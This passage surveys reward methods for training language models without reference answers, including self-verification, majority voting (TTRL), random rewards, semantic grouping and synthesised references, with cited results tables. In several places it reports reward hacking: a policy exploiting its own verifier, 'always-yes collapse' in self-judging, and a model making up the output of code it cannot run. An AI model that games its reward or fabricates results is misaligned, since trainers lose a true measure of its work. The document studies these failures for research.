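He and colleagues saw both effects when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Responses became very short under the probability reward and repetitive under two entropy rewards. They suggest that averaging the log-probability over the tokens would probably correct the bias towards short answers. But one of the entropy rewards, which they call trajectory-level entropy, is this average, and it led to repetition. Normalising for length may therefore just replace very short responses with repetitive ones.

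Self-certainty held up better, declining only gradually, which He et al. attribute to a weaker push towards extreme probabilities. It was less sensitive to the training settings but brought smaller improvements. It is also an average over tokens, so repetition could in principle raise it too.

### A policy that checks its own arithmetic

In the Countdown task, the policy has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For the numbers 3, 7 and 25 and the target 46, one solution is 25 + 3 × 7. The policy has to search through combinations to find it, but checking it takes only two short calculations and confirming that each number appears once.

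He and colleagues used this task to test whether a policy can supply its own reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 problems and held back 1,000 for validation. The policy wrote an expression, then received a second prompt to check it and return true or false, and this verdict was the reward. For comparison, they trained the same models with trajectory-level entropy as the reward, and with ground-truth rewards from a program that evaluates the expression.

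Both models reached higher validation accuracy with self-verification than with the entropy reward. He et al. do not quantify the remaining gap to the true rewards. The entropy reward is also a weak baseline, since it had already led to repetition on the mathematics problems. Majority voting or self-certainty would have been a more demanding comparison.

Around step 200, the policy's verdicts became less accurate, which He and colleagues interpret as an attempt to exploit the verifier. The verdicts' agreement with the true rewards then recovered and stayed above 50%. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because a verifier that accepted every answer would agree with the true reward whenever the policy was right, so agreement can rise simply because the policy improves. The true reward kept rising throughout, which is better evidence against exploitation.

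Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made a large difference. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B started above 60% accuracy, higher than the base model's final result, and rose to over 80%. It also worked with both verification prompts that He and colleagues tried, whereas the base model worked with only one. The prompt that failed with the base model was a short list of four checks. The one that worked also told the model not to look for its own solution and to reject anything that was empty or not an arithmetic expression. The instruction to reject such answers may have blocked the kind of content-free answers that fool other graders, but the experiment did not test it separately.

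### From arithmetic to open answers

A Countdown prompt gives the numbers, the target and the rules, so a policy that can do arithmetic can detect its own mistakes. The contract question does not state the law, so the policy can check the claim that a price tag is an invitation to treat only if it has learned the rule it needed to write the answer. If it has wrongly learned that the tag is an offer, it will probably make the same mistake when answering and when checking.

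Long answers are harder still to check, because no single calculation can show whether all their claims are correct. Success on Countdown is therefore weak evidence that a policy could check a legal opinion or a medical explanation, and even on Countdown, a short program checks answers better than the policy does.

Dash and colleagues tested self-verification on a task between these extremes. Their policy learned to follow instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points about Paris without using a certain word." Many responses are valid, so there is no single reference. As in their experiments with a separate grader, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the checklists. During training, the policy wrote responses and then judged whether they satisfied each checklist item.

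With the simplest version, the score on the rule-based IFEval test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. When the grader is separate, the policy can increase its expected reward only by changing its responses. In this version, the same parameters $\theta$ also determine the verdicts, so training can increase the reward by making the policy a more lenient judge. The policy ends up approving almost every item, which Dash and colleagues call always-yes collapse.

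Their method, Soft-SVeRL, counteracts this in several ways:

- The policy judges each item several times, which reduces the noise in the reward.
- It also trains as a judge on examples with known labels.
- Further training examples come from its current responses. An item counts as satisfied if at least 75% of the verdicts are yes and as unsatisfied if at most 37.5% are. The method discards the cases in between.
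- When a response fails the checklist as a whole, a penalty lowers the probability of yes for items that received any yes verdicts.

After 100 steps, the version with labelled examples, three verdicts per item and a strong penalty scored 74.8% on IFEval. A weaker penalty raised this to 75.6%, probably because the strong one also suppressed correct approvals. Adding the policy's own responses raised the score to 76.3%, and using eight verdicts instead of three raised it to 77.0%. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so the smaller gains may be noise.

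The total gain of about three points is small compared with what a stronger judge achieved. In separate 200-step runs with the same checklists, using GPT-OSS-20B as a fixed judge raised the score to 82.4%. Using the initial policy as a fixed judge avoided the collapse but left the score at 73.8%, no better than before training. Soft-SVeRL did better than the fixed initial policy, but it had labelled examples, which are a form of outside supervision.

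Dash and colleagues tested one 7B model on one kind of task, and the requirements on their checklists came from the instructions. A checklist written from the contract question alone could require the response to say whether the shop has to sell and to give a legal reason. An answer that calls the tag an offer would meet both requirements. Whoever writes the checklist would need to know the law to add an item that rejects that answer.

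## Self-consistency as a substitute for the reference answer

Self-consistency methods sample several answers to the same problem from the same model and treat the most frequent one as correct. They rely on the model giving the right answer more often than any other, which it may do even if it cannot verify a single answer. Researchers first used the idea to choose an answer, then to select training examples, and later to compute a reward.

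### From choosing answers to training on them

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples so that the model reasons before it answers. They sampled 40 solutions per question and kept the most frequent final answer, ignoring the reasoning. This replaced the usual greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so yields a single solution. On GSM8K, the change raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% without training or labels. A much weaker 20-billion-parameter model improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

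In one of their problems, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled solution subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60. Another worked out that the second stop was at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both reached the correct answer, 25.

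The gain from voting depends on variety among the solutions. When the model wrote only short equations, which leave little room for different approaches, voting raised accuracy from 5.0% to 6.5%. Weighting each solution's vote by its probability made almost no difference on GSM8K (74.1% against 74.4% for a plain count), because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong solutions.

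Wang and colleagues suggested that the voted answers could also serve as training data. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) did this by fine-tuning a model on its own solutions that had reached the majority answer. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained the model on preference pairs, in which a response with a frequent answer was preferred to one with a rare answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the vote as a reward in reinforcement learning.

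### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a problem has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The majority of five samples is right if at least three of them are:

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683$$

Taking more votes raises accuracy if each sample is right more than half the time and lowers it if each is right less than half the time. When each sample is right with probability 0.6, voting over five samples gives 68.3% accuracy, and voting over 65 gives about 95%. When the probability is 0.4, accuracy falls to 31.7% with five samples and about 5% with 65.

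Most problems have more than two possible answers, so the correct one can win a vote by being the most frequent, even without a majority. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each. A single sample is wrong 70% of the time, but a vote among 64 samples selects the correct answer over 95% of the time.

Self-consistency works because a calculation can go wrong in many places and each mistake usually produces a different number, while valid approaches all lead to the same one. Wang and colleagues state this as a hypothesis, and their results support it. On GSM8K, the share of samples that agreed with the chosen answer was highly correlated with accuracy.

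Counting votes also requires recognising when two answers are the same, which is harder for sentences and longer answers than for numbers.

### Errors that all the samples share

A model's errors sometimes concentrate on one answer. If the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct one 30% of the time, a vote among 64 samples selects the correct answer only about one time in six, which is worse than taking a single sample. With more samples, this probability falls towards zero.

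The samples are drawn independently, but they all come from the same model. Drawing more gives a better estimate of the model's most probable answer but doesn't change whether that answer is correct. In the contract case, a model that has wrongly learned that a price tag is an offer will conclude in most of its 64 samples that the shop has to sell, even if the wording of the argument varies.

A model's average accuracy does not determine whether majority voting will help. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a set of two-answer problems. If it has a 60% chance of being right on every problem, a majority vote among 65 samples scores about 95%. If it instead has a 90% chance on half the problems and a 30% chance on the other half, the vote gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, so it scores about 50%, which is worse than a single sample.

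The benefit of additional samples shrinks quickly. Wang and colleagues found that five or ten samples usually brought most of the gain.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo and colleagues call their method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), because it updates the model on the problems of the test itself. It repeats the following steps for each problem:

1. The current policy produces 64 responses, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
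2. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, which takes the place of the reference.
3. The method keeps 32 of the responses for the update. A response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO updates the policy, and the next vote uses the updated policy.

If $b_1,\dots,b_{64}$ are the extracted answers, the pseudo-label and the majority-vote reward are

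$$\hat a = \arg\max_b \sum_{i=1}^{64} \mathbb{1}(b_i = b), \qquad r_i = \mathbb{1}(b_i = \hat a)$$

Using half of the responses for the update takes less computation, and the vote still draws on the full sample. Zuo and colleagues trained for 80 passes over the 30 problems of AIME 2024, so the policy produced about 5,000 responses to each problem.

Because of GRPO's normalisation, the update reinforces each matching response most strongly when agreement is low, which is when the vote is least trustworthy. Each matching response gets an advantage of +0.77 if 20 of the 32 responses match the pseudo-label, but +2.32 if only 5 do.

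### Results

Zuo and colleagues trained on each benchmark's questions without their answers and then measured accuracy on the same questions. The scores therefore measure how well a model can adapt to a given set of problems, whereas the usual test uses unseen ones. Each cell gives the accuracy before training and then after it, in per cent. AMC is a set of 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions.

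| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
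| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0.0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 1.9 → 2.5 | 16.3 → 22.9 | 42.3 → 52.4 | |

TTRL's best-known result is raising Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, or about eight more problems out of 30. The same model got slightly worse on GPQA. It started at 29.1%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the correct option was probably not its most frequent answer on many questions. Wrong answers are also more likely to agree when there are only three wrong options than when a calculation could produce many different numbers. Models that started higher on GPQA mostly improved. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) later reported that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 36.4% to 48.5% on GPQA, but only from 70.4% to 77.6% on MATH-500.

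On MATH-500, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the vote gave almost the same learning curve as training it on the true answers to the test. Zuo and colleagues also found that models trained on one benchmark improved on the others, so they had not simply settled on an answer to each training question.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 22.3% of the hardest, so something other than difficulty was evidently limiting it on the easy ones. Training raised these scores to 71.2% and 39.2%. It also shortened the average response to the easiest problems from 2,339 tokens to 624, where the limit was 3,072. Many of the early responses may have run on without stating an answer in a form that the program could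 extract.

### Going beyond the first vote

If a model only learned to always give its own majority answer, its accuracy would rise to that of the initial vote but no higher. Such training is called sharpening because it moves probability onto answers the model already favoured. Zuo and colleagues regard the initial vote's accuracy as the natural upper limit for earlier methods that fine-tune a model on its majority answers.

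TTRL exceeded this ceiling. On AMC, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above the initial accuracy of a vote among 16 samples, so the most frequent answer must have changed from wrong to right on some problems. The vote on those problems could not have caused this by itself, since it initially rewarded the wrong answer. More likely, the policy learned something from other problems, such as a useful method or how to finish its answers, which improved later votes. The pseudo-labels improved along with the policy because TTRL recomputes them throughout training.

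On AIME 2024, the headline gain looks more like sharpening. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right on 37% of the problems, and the trained model scored 40.2%. The model would have achieved most of that gain by giving its original majority answer every time.

### Right rewards from a wrong label

Zuo and colleagues report that 92% of the rewards equalled those the true answers would have given, even though the initial vote was right on only 37% of the problems. They call the reason a "Lucky Hit". A wrong answer should receive a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong.

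Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 7, and eight samples give 12, 12, 3, 5, 8, 9, 20 and 31. The most common answer is 12, so the two samples that gave it receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive 0. Six of the eight rewards are correct, which is an accuracy of 75%. But the samples that answered 12 get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, so the update reinforces only a wrong answer. This is worse than no update. With the true answer as the reference, all eight rewards would have been 0 and the policy would have learned nothing from this problem.

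The result would have been even worse if one of the six had answered 7, because that sample would also have received −0.58 and the update would have made the correct answer less likely.

The same reasoning explains how 92% of all rewards can be right when 63% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. A correct pseudo-label makes every reward right, and even if the label is wrong, only the samples that match it or have the correct answer are rewarded wrongly. These two groups must therefore make up about 13% of the samples on the mislabelled problems. The answers were indeed widely scattered, and before training the most frequent answer accounted for only 16.6% of all responses.

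A reward that was always 0 would have been nearly as accurate. The policy was right only about 13% of the time, so such a reward would be correct for about 87% of the responses, but the policy would learn nothing from it. Zuo and colleagues point out that a weaker model can have more accurate rewards because it makes more mistakes. For the same reason, the accuracy of the rewards is a poor measure of how much the policy can learn from them.

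Training again depends on $T-F$, the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. A correct majority-vote label gives the same rewards as a perfect checker, but a wrong one makes $T-F$ negative for that problem, as a wrong reference does if the policy shares its mistake. The scattering of errors limits how often the policy is rewarded for a wrong answer, but it doesn't make those rewards useful. Progress must therefore come from the problems where the vote is right, or from effects that don't depend on the label.

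*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that is meant to produce fewer wrong labels. It weights each vote by the model's confidence in its reasoning steps, so two confident responses can outvote three uncertain ones, and it trains different subgroups of responses towards different labels. Averaged over four mathematics tests, the combined method beat TTRL by 1.8 to 4.4 points, depending on the model. Because the confidence comes from the same model, the weighting can't correct a mistake the model makes confidently.

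### Gains from random rewards

TTRL's results are also harder to interpret because Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves when trained with random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model on mathematics problems with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500. Unlike in TTRL, the training problems were separate from the test questions. They computed the majority labels once, from 64 responses of the initial model. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

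| A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| it gives the correct answer | +29.1 |
| it gives the majority answer | +27.1 |
| it gives a majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| it contains an answer in a box | +13.8 |

In the second row, voting comes within two points of the true answers. But random rewards and wrong majority answers achieved most of the same gain, so this result is weak evidence that the vote supplied useful information.

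Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to a behavior they call code reasoning. In 65% of its responses, the model wrote Python code and then made up the output because it could not run the code. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, far more often than the rest. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of code-reasoning responses to about 90% or more. Forcing every response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

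Random rewards should not favour any habit, because their advantages average out to zero. The 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues attributes the effect to clipping. If an update is limited to 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 reaches that limit at 0.6. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach it only at 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its increase. On balance, this favours tokens that were already likely. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the reliable gain disappeared, although individual runs still drifted up or down.

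Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They derive a bound on the clipping bias and conclude that the bias is too small to act as a learning signal. In their account, clipping makes the policy more deterministic, which by itself does not guarantee better answers. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, where Shao and colleagues had seldom found any. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports an intermediate result, with such rewards helping a Llama model on only two tasks.

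The prompt may also contribute. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction can elicit mathematical behaviour even without a problem to solve, and random updates can then reinforce some of that behaviour. Gupta and Joshi point out that the studies of random rewards differ in their prompts, clipping and models, which may explain why they disagree.

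### Memorised test problems

Memorised test problems may also explain the gains, and not only on MATH-500. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and measured how often they reproduced the rest exactly:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
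| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, against 2.4% for Llama. Qwen gained most from TTRL on the first three tests. If a model has memorised an answer but does not always produce it, that answer is likely to win the vote, and training will make the model give it more often. This would raise the score without improving the model's reasoning. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to identify the layers through which uninformative rewards switch a model from reasoning to recall.

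To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions with random numbers, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding only wrong majority answers did not help reliably either, although the same reward had clearly improved the model on MATH-500.

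This last result also bears on the "Lucky Hit" argument. Wrong answers to long calculations vary widely, so most responses should have correctly received a reward of 0 even though every label was wrong. Wu and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of these rewards, but if it was high, it was not enough for the model to learn.

They did not test the ordinary majority-vote reward, whose labels are sometimes right. Their experiment therefore shows that gains on MATH-500 can be misleading, but not that voting fails on new problems.

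### Other models and newer problems

Better evidence for voting comes from models that had not memorised the tests. Zuo and colleagues found that TTRL raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 by 15 points. *Beyond Majority Voting* repeated the comparison, and the same model rose from 49.1% to 62.9% on MATH-500 and from 19.3% to 32.1% on AMC. Memorisation is unlikely to explain these gains, since the Llama model that Wu and colleagues examined could complete almost none of these problems. Random rewards are also unlikely to have produced them, because Wu and colleagues found that such rewards did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. The vote seems to have provided some information about which of the model's answers were correct.

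Shao and colleagues ran TTRL on ten models and found strong gains for the Qwen models but often none for the Llama and OLMo2 models. With labels from a fixed vote, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved, but OLMo2-7B improved only with the correct answers. Their Llama model started at 36.8% on MATH-500, about 12 points lower than in the other two studies, so different prompts or settings may explain part of the disagreement.

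AIME 2025 is a cleaner test of Qwen2.5 because its problems are newer than the model. Shao and colleagues found that training on correct answers had a clear advantage on this test, while all the other rewards, including the majority vote, changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Beyond Majority Voting* reports that TTRL, which trains on the test questions themselves, raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 3.1% to 9.9%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved none of the problems before training and about 1% afterwards. Its samples had contained no correct answers, so a majority vote could not select one.

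## Finding agreement among long answers

A majority vote counts identical answers, but two long answers are almost never identical. If eight rollouts each answer the contract question in three sentences, a string comparison finds eight different answers with one vote each. The software breaks the tie by picking one answer as the pseudo-label. That rollout gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of +2.65, while the other seven each get a reward of 0 and an advantage of −0.38, so the update reinforces an arbitrary answer.

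He et al. note that many general tasks lack suitable criteria for voting. To supply such criteria, researchers have grouped answers by meaning, asked a model to pick the most typical answer, counted votes for individual claims, and had a model write a new reference from all the samples.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Grouping by meaning puts equivalent answers together. For each pair, a model reads the question and both answers and tests whether each entails the other. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar used such groups in 2023 to define semantic entropy, a measure of a language model's uncertainty, and Farquhar and colleagues applied it in 2024 to detect invented answers. If $G$ samples fall into the groups $c_1,\dots,c_M$, the semantic entropy is

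$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(c_j)\log p(c_j), \qquad p(c_j) = \frac{|c_j|}{G}$$

Semantic entropy is 0 if all $G$ samples have the same meaning and $\log G$ if no two do. *SEED-GRPO* (2025) gives an example of the maximum, a question whose six sampled answers all differ in meaning.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, built a training method on this measure, Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO). The reward for a rollout is the share of samples in its group. Suppose eight answers form groups of 4, 2, 1 and 1:

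| Group | EMPO reward | EMPO advantage | Majority-vote reward | Majority-vote advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four answers | 0.5 | +0.96 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Two answers | 0.25 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Each single answer | 0.125 | −1.35 | 0 | −1.00 |

Both rewards favour the largest group, but EMPO discourages the pair less than a vote does and the single answers more. If the pair is correct, EMPO therefore suppresses it more slowly. If all eight answers differ, each earns 0.125 and the policy learns nothing from the question, which is better than reinforcing an arbitrarily chosen answer.

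The policy's average reward is the sum of the squared shares, $\sum_j p(c_j)^2$, which is largest when every answer has the same meaning. EMPO could therefore push the policy towards confident wrong answers. To limit this risk, Zhang and colleagues skip questions with very high entropy, where the largest group is unreliable, and questions with very low entropy, where the answers already agree.

### The cost of comparing every pair

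Eight answers form 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs, and testing each pair in both directions takes 56 tests. A grader with a reference answer would need only eight comparisons. The 64 samples that TTRL uses for its vote form 2,016 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues save time by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group and stopping at the first match. Eight answers need seven comparisons if they are all equivalent, and the full 28 only if they all differ. The paper defines the groups by entailment in both directions, but its published code runs one test per comparison. The prompt presents the earlier answer as the ground truth and the new one as a student's answer.

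For mathematics, a program compares the answers. For other questions, Zhang and colleagues use Ma and colleagues' 1.5B grader and compare its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". With 12 rollouts per question, training a 7B model this way took 14.6 hours on eight A100 processors, compared with 12.4 hours for GRPO with reference answers.

### Errors in the grouping

Suppose the grader splits the group of four into two pairs, perhaps because two of the answers use the term "invitation to treat" and two paraphrase it. That leaves three pairs and two single answers. Each paired answer earns 0.25, for an advantage of +0.58. Before the split, the answers in the original pair had an advantage of −0.58. If they wrongly claim that the shop has to sell, the update now makes that claim more likely, even though the grader grouped those two answers correctly.

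Zhang and colleagues first grouped answers with DeBERTa, a language model with 300 million parameters. It grouped them poorly, and reward hacking often occurred during training. They then switched to the 1.5B grader, and training worked on general questions.

A grader's verdicts can also contradict each other. Consider three answers to the contract question:

- A: "The shop may refuse, because the tag only invites offers."
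- B: "The shop may refuse."
- C: "The shop may refuse, because the tag is an offer that it can withdraw."

None of these answers match under strict entailment in both directions, since B gives no reason. But a grader that overlooks missing reasons would match B with both A and C, even though A and C contradict each other. The shortcut of comparing against one member of a group then makes the groups depend on the order of the answers. If A comes first, B may join it, which gives A's group 2/3 of the answers. If C comes first, B may join C instead, which leaves A alone with 1/3. If B comes first, all three end up in one group, and A's share is 1.

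Counting matches directly removes the dependence on order but can give the highest reward to an answer without a reason. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses a reward equal to the share of the other samples that agree with an answer. With the tolerant grader, B, which gives no reason, would earn 1, while A and C would each earn 1/2. The paper also mentions CoRE, which takes the pseudo-label from a graph of rollouts. CoRE looks for a dominant set, a cluster of answers with strong links to one another, so it does not need every chain of matches to be consistent.

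Even a correct grouping discards information. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) argues that these methods may overlook differences within a group. It describes kernel-based entropy, which scores how similar each pair of answers is instead of sorting answers into separate groups.

### Results with short final answers

Zhang and colleagues apply EMPO only to the final boxed answer, ignoring the reasoning before it. Their 18,000 general questions come from NaturalReasoning, and they removed questions that contained "prove" or "proof" or had reference answers longer than 128 characters. The experiment therefore tests only short free-form answers.

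Comparing whole long answers would be much harder. If an answer could include any of ten optional points, each with a probability of one half, two answers would contain exactly the same points only once in 1,024 pairs. Nearly every answer would form its own group, and the rewards would all be equal.

The trained models took two multiple-choice tests, from which a program extracted the chosen letters, so no model judged the outcome (accuracy in per cent):

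| Qwen2.5 base model | Test | Before training | Five examples in the prompt | EMPO | GRPO with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | MMLU-Pro | 6.8 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| 7B | MMLU-Pro | 32.1 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| 14B | MMLU-Pro | 32.7 | 51.4 | 58.8 | 59.6 |
| 3B | GPQA | 11.2 | 13.8 | 20.6 | 17.1 |
| 7B | GPQA | 15.9 | 23.5 | 28.8 | 33.8 |
| 14B | GPQA | 30.6 | 33.2 | 35.3 | 35.6 |

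Much of the improvement probably comes from learning the answer format. The 7B model started at 15.9% on GPQA, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it often gave no usable answer. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised MMLU-Pro scores considerably without any training. Compared with prompting this way, EMPO gained 3.3 points on the 7B model and 7.4 on the 14B model, but lost 1.2 on the 3B model. The 14B result is the most encouraging because EMPO came within a point of training with reference answers on both tests.

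### Asking for the most consistent answer

A model can also compare all the answers at once. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put every sampled answer into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. This takes one call instead of 28 comparisons, and the answers do not have to match exactly. In one example, each answer is a different list of names, and the model selects the list whose names appear most often in the others.

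Chen and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that measures whether a model answers truthfully. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 graded the answers. Selecting among eight answers instead of using greedy decoding raised the share of truthful ones from 62.1% to 67.7% for Google's PaLM 2-L and from 79.8% to 82.5% for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The smaller gain is uncertain because the GPT-3 grades match human judgments on only about 90% to 95% of answers.

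On summaries of government reports, selecting the most consistent answer raised ROUGE-1, which measures the words shared with a human-written summary, from 38.8 to 40.2. Selecting the most detailed answer worked better by this measure, raising the score to 42.4.

The model has to keep track of many answers at once, which gets harder as the prompt grows. On GSM8K, accuracy fell when Chen and colleagues doubled the number of samples from 8 to 16. They suggest that the model has trouble with long prompts and counts imperfectly. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) gives an example in which a model asked to find the most consistent of several programs names one without comparing them. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) reports that the method loses accuracy on short-answer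 benchmarks. Oh and Lee instead select answers by comparing learned embeddings, which adds at most 0.9% to the running time.

These experiments select an answer without training the model. A trainer could use the selected answer as the pseudo-label, but the label would contain any mistakes in that answer, even if other rollouts don't have them.

### Voting on claims

Long answers that differ as a whole may still share many claims. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERPO*, tested a reward based on this. A frozen copy of the initial policy extracts the separate claims from a group of answers and determines which answers support each claim. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if answer $i$ supports claim $j$ and 0 otherwise. The reward counts only the claims that at least half of the answers support:

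$$p_j = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_{ij}, \qquad \mathcal{T} = \{j : p_j \ge 0.5\}, \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{T}} A_{ij}$$

Suppose seven of eight answers to the contract question say that the shop may refuse, five say that the tag is an invitation to treat, three say that the customer makes the offer, and one says that a contract for a coat must be in writing. Only the first two claims reach the threshold. An answer that makes both earns 1, and an answer that makes only the first earns 0.5.

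The true claim about the customer adds nothing to the reward because too few answers make it. The reward is a form of recall that uses popular claims in place of reference claims, so it doesn't penalise false additions such as the claim about writing. If all eight answers make a claim, it adds the same amount to each reward, and GRPO cancels that amount when it subtracts the mean. The vote therefore affects training only through claims that most but not all of the answers make.

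For comparison, Wang and colleagues also tried a vote on whole responses. The frozen copy reduces each response to its main recommendation, then a program groups the recommendations by the words they share and rewards the largest group. This has the same weakness as Jaccard similarity, because two recommendations can use the same words and still contradict each other.

### Writing a new reference from all the samples

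Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Compute as Teacher*, use the samples to write an answer that may be better than any of them. Their method does the following for each question:

1. The policy writes eight answers.
2. A frozen copy of the initial policy reads them, without the question, and combines them into a new answer. This synthesis becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The frozen copy writes a rubric of five or more yes-or-no criteria from the synthesis.
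4. A grader checks each of the eight answers against each criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria the answer meets.

From the third step on, this is the reference-based rubric method, except that nobody has checked the reference. The grader can still make its usual errors, and any mistake in the synthesis can become a criterion. For example, if the synthesis calls the price tag an offer, answers that correctly call it an invitation to treat may lose reward. With five criteria, the grader must give 40 verdicts per question, though each is short.

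A synthesis can be right even if every rollout is partly wrong. The reference for the contract question makes three claims. Suppose each of three rollouts gets a different claim wrong and the other two right. Each claim is then right in two of the three rollouts, so a model that follows the majority on each claim writes a fully correct answer.

Combining samples claim by claim matters more as answers get longer. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Only 11% of such answers are entirely correct, and there is a 40% chance that none of eight samples is entirely correct. But each claim has a 94% chance of being right in at least five of the eight samples, so there is a 56% chance that this holds for all ten. A synthesis that followed the majority on each claim would therefore be entirely correct about five times as often as a single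 sample. The advantage shrinks if the samples share mistakes.

Jayalath and colleagues measured such corrections on MATH-500, where the answers are known. On about 1% of the problems, the synthesis was right although all eight samples were wrong. In one of these problems, several samples had errors in the same division, and the synthesis did the calculation correctly. With eight samples from Qwen3-4B, the synthesis was right 85% of the time, compared with 81% for a majority vote. With only one sample, it was right 80% of the time, barely more than the 79% for the sample itself, so the gain depended on having several attempts to compare.

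For health questions, the prompt includes instructions to reconcile differences but also to preserve all key insights. A synthesis may therefore include a false statement that appears in only one rollout, whereas a vote on claims would exclude it.

The training experiments used HealthBench. Jayalath and colleagues held back 500 conversations for testing and trained on the rest without reference answers. GPT-4o graded the answers in training and also scored the test, using rubrics written by physicians (scores in per cent, with standard errors of about one point):

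| Policy | Before training | Synthesis of eight answers, no training | Trained on rubrics from the synthesis | Trained on physicians' rubrics | Trained on direct comparison with the synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 35 | 39 | 43 | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39 | 42 | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 32 | 38 | 40 | 18 |

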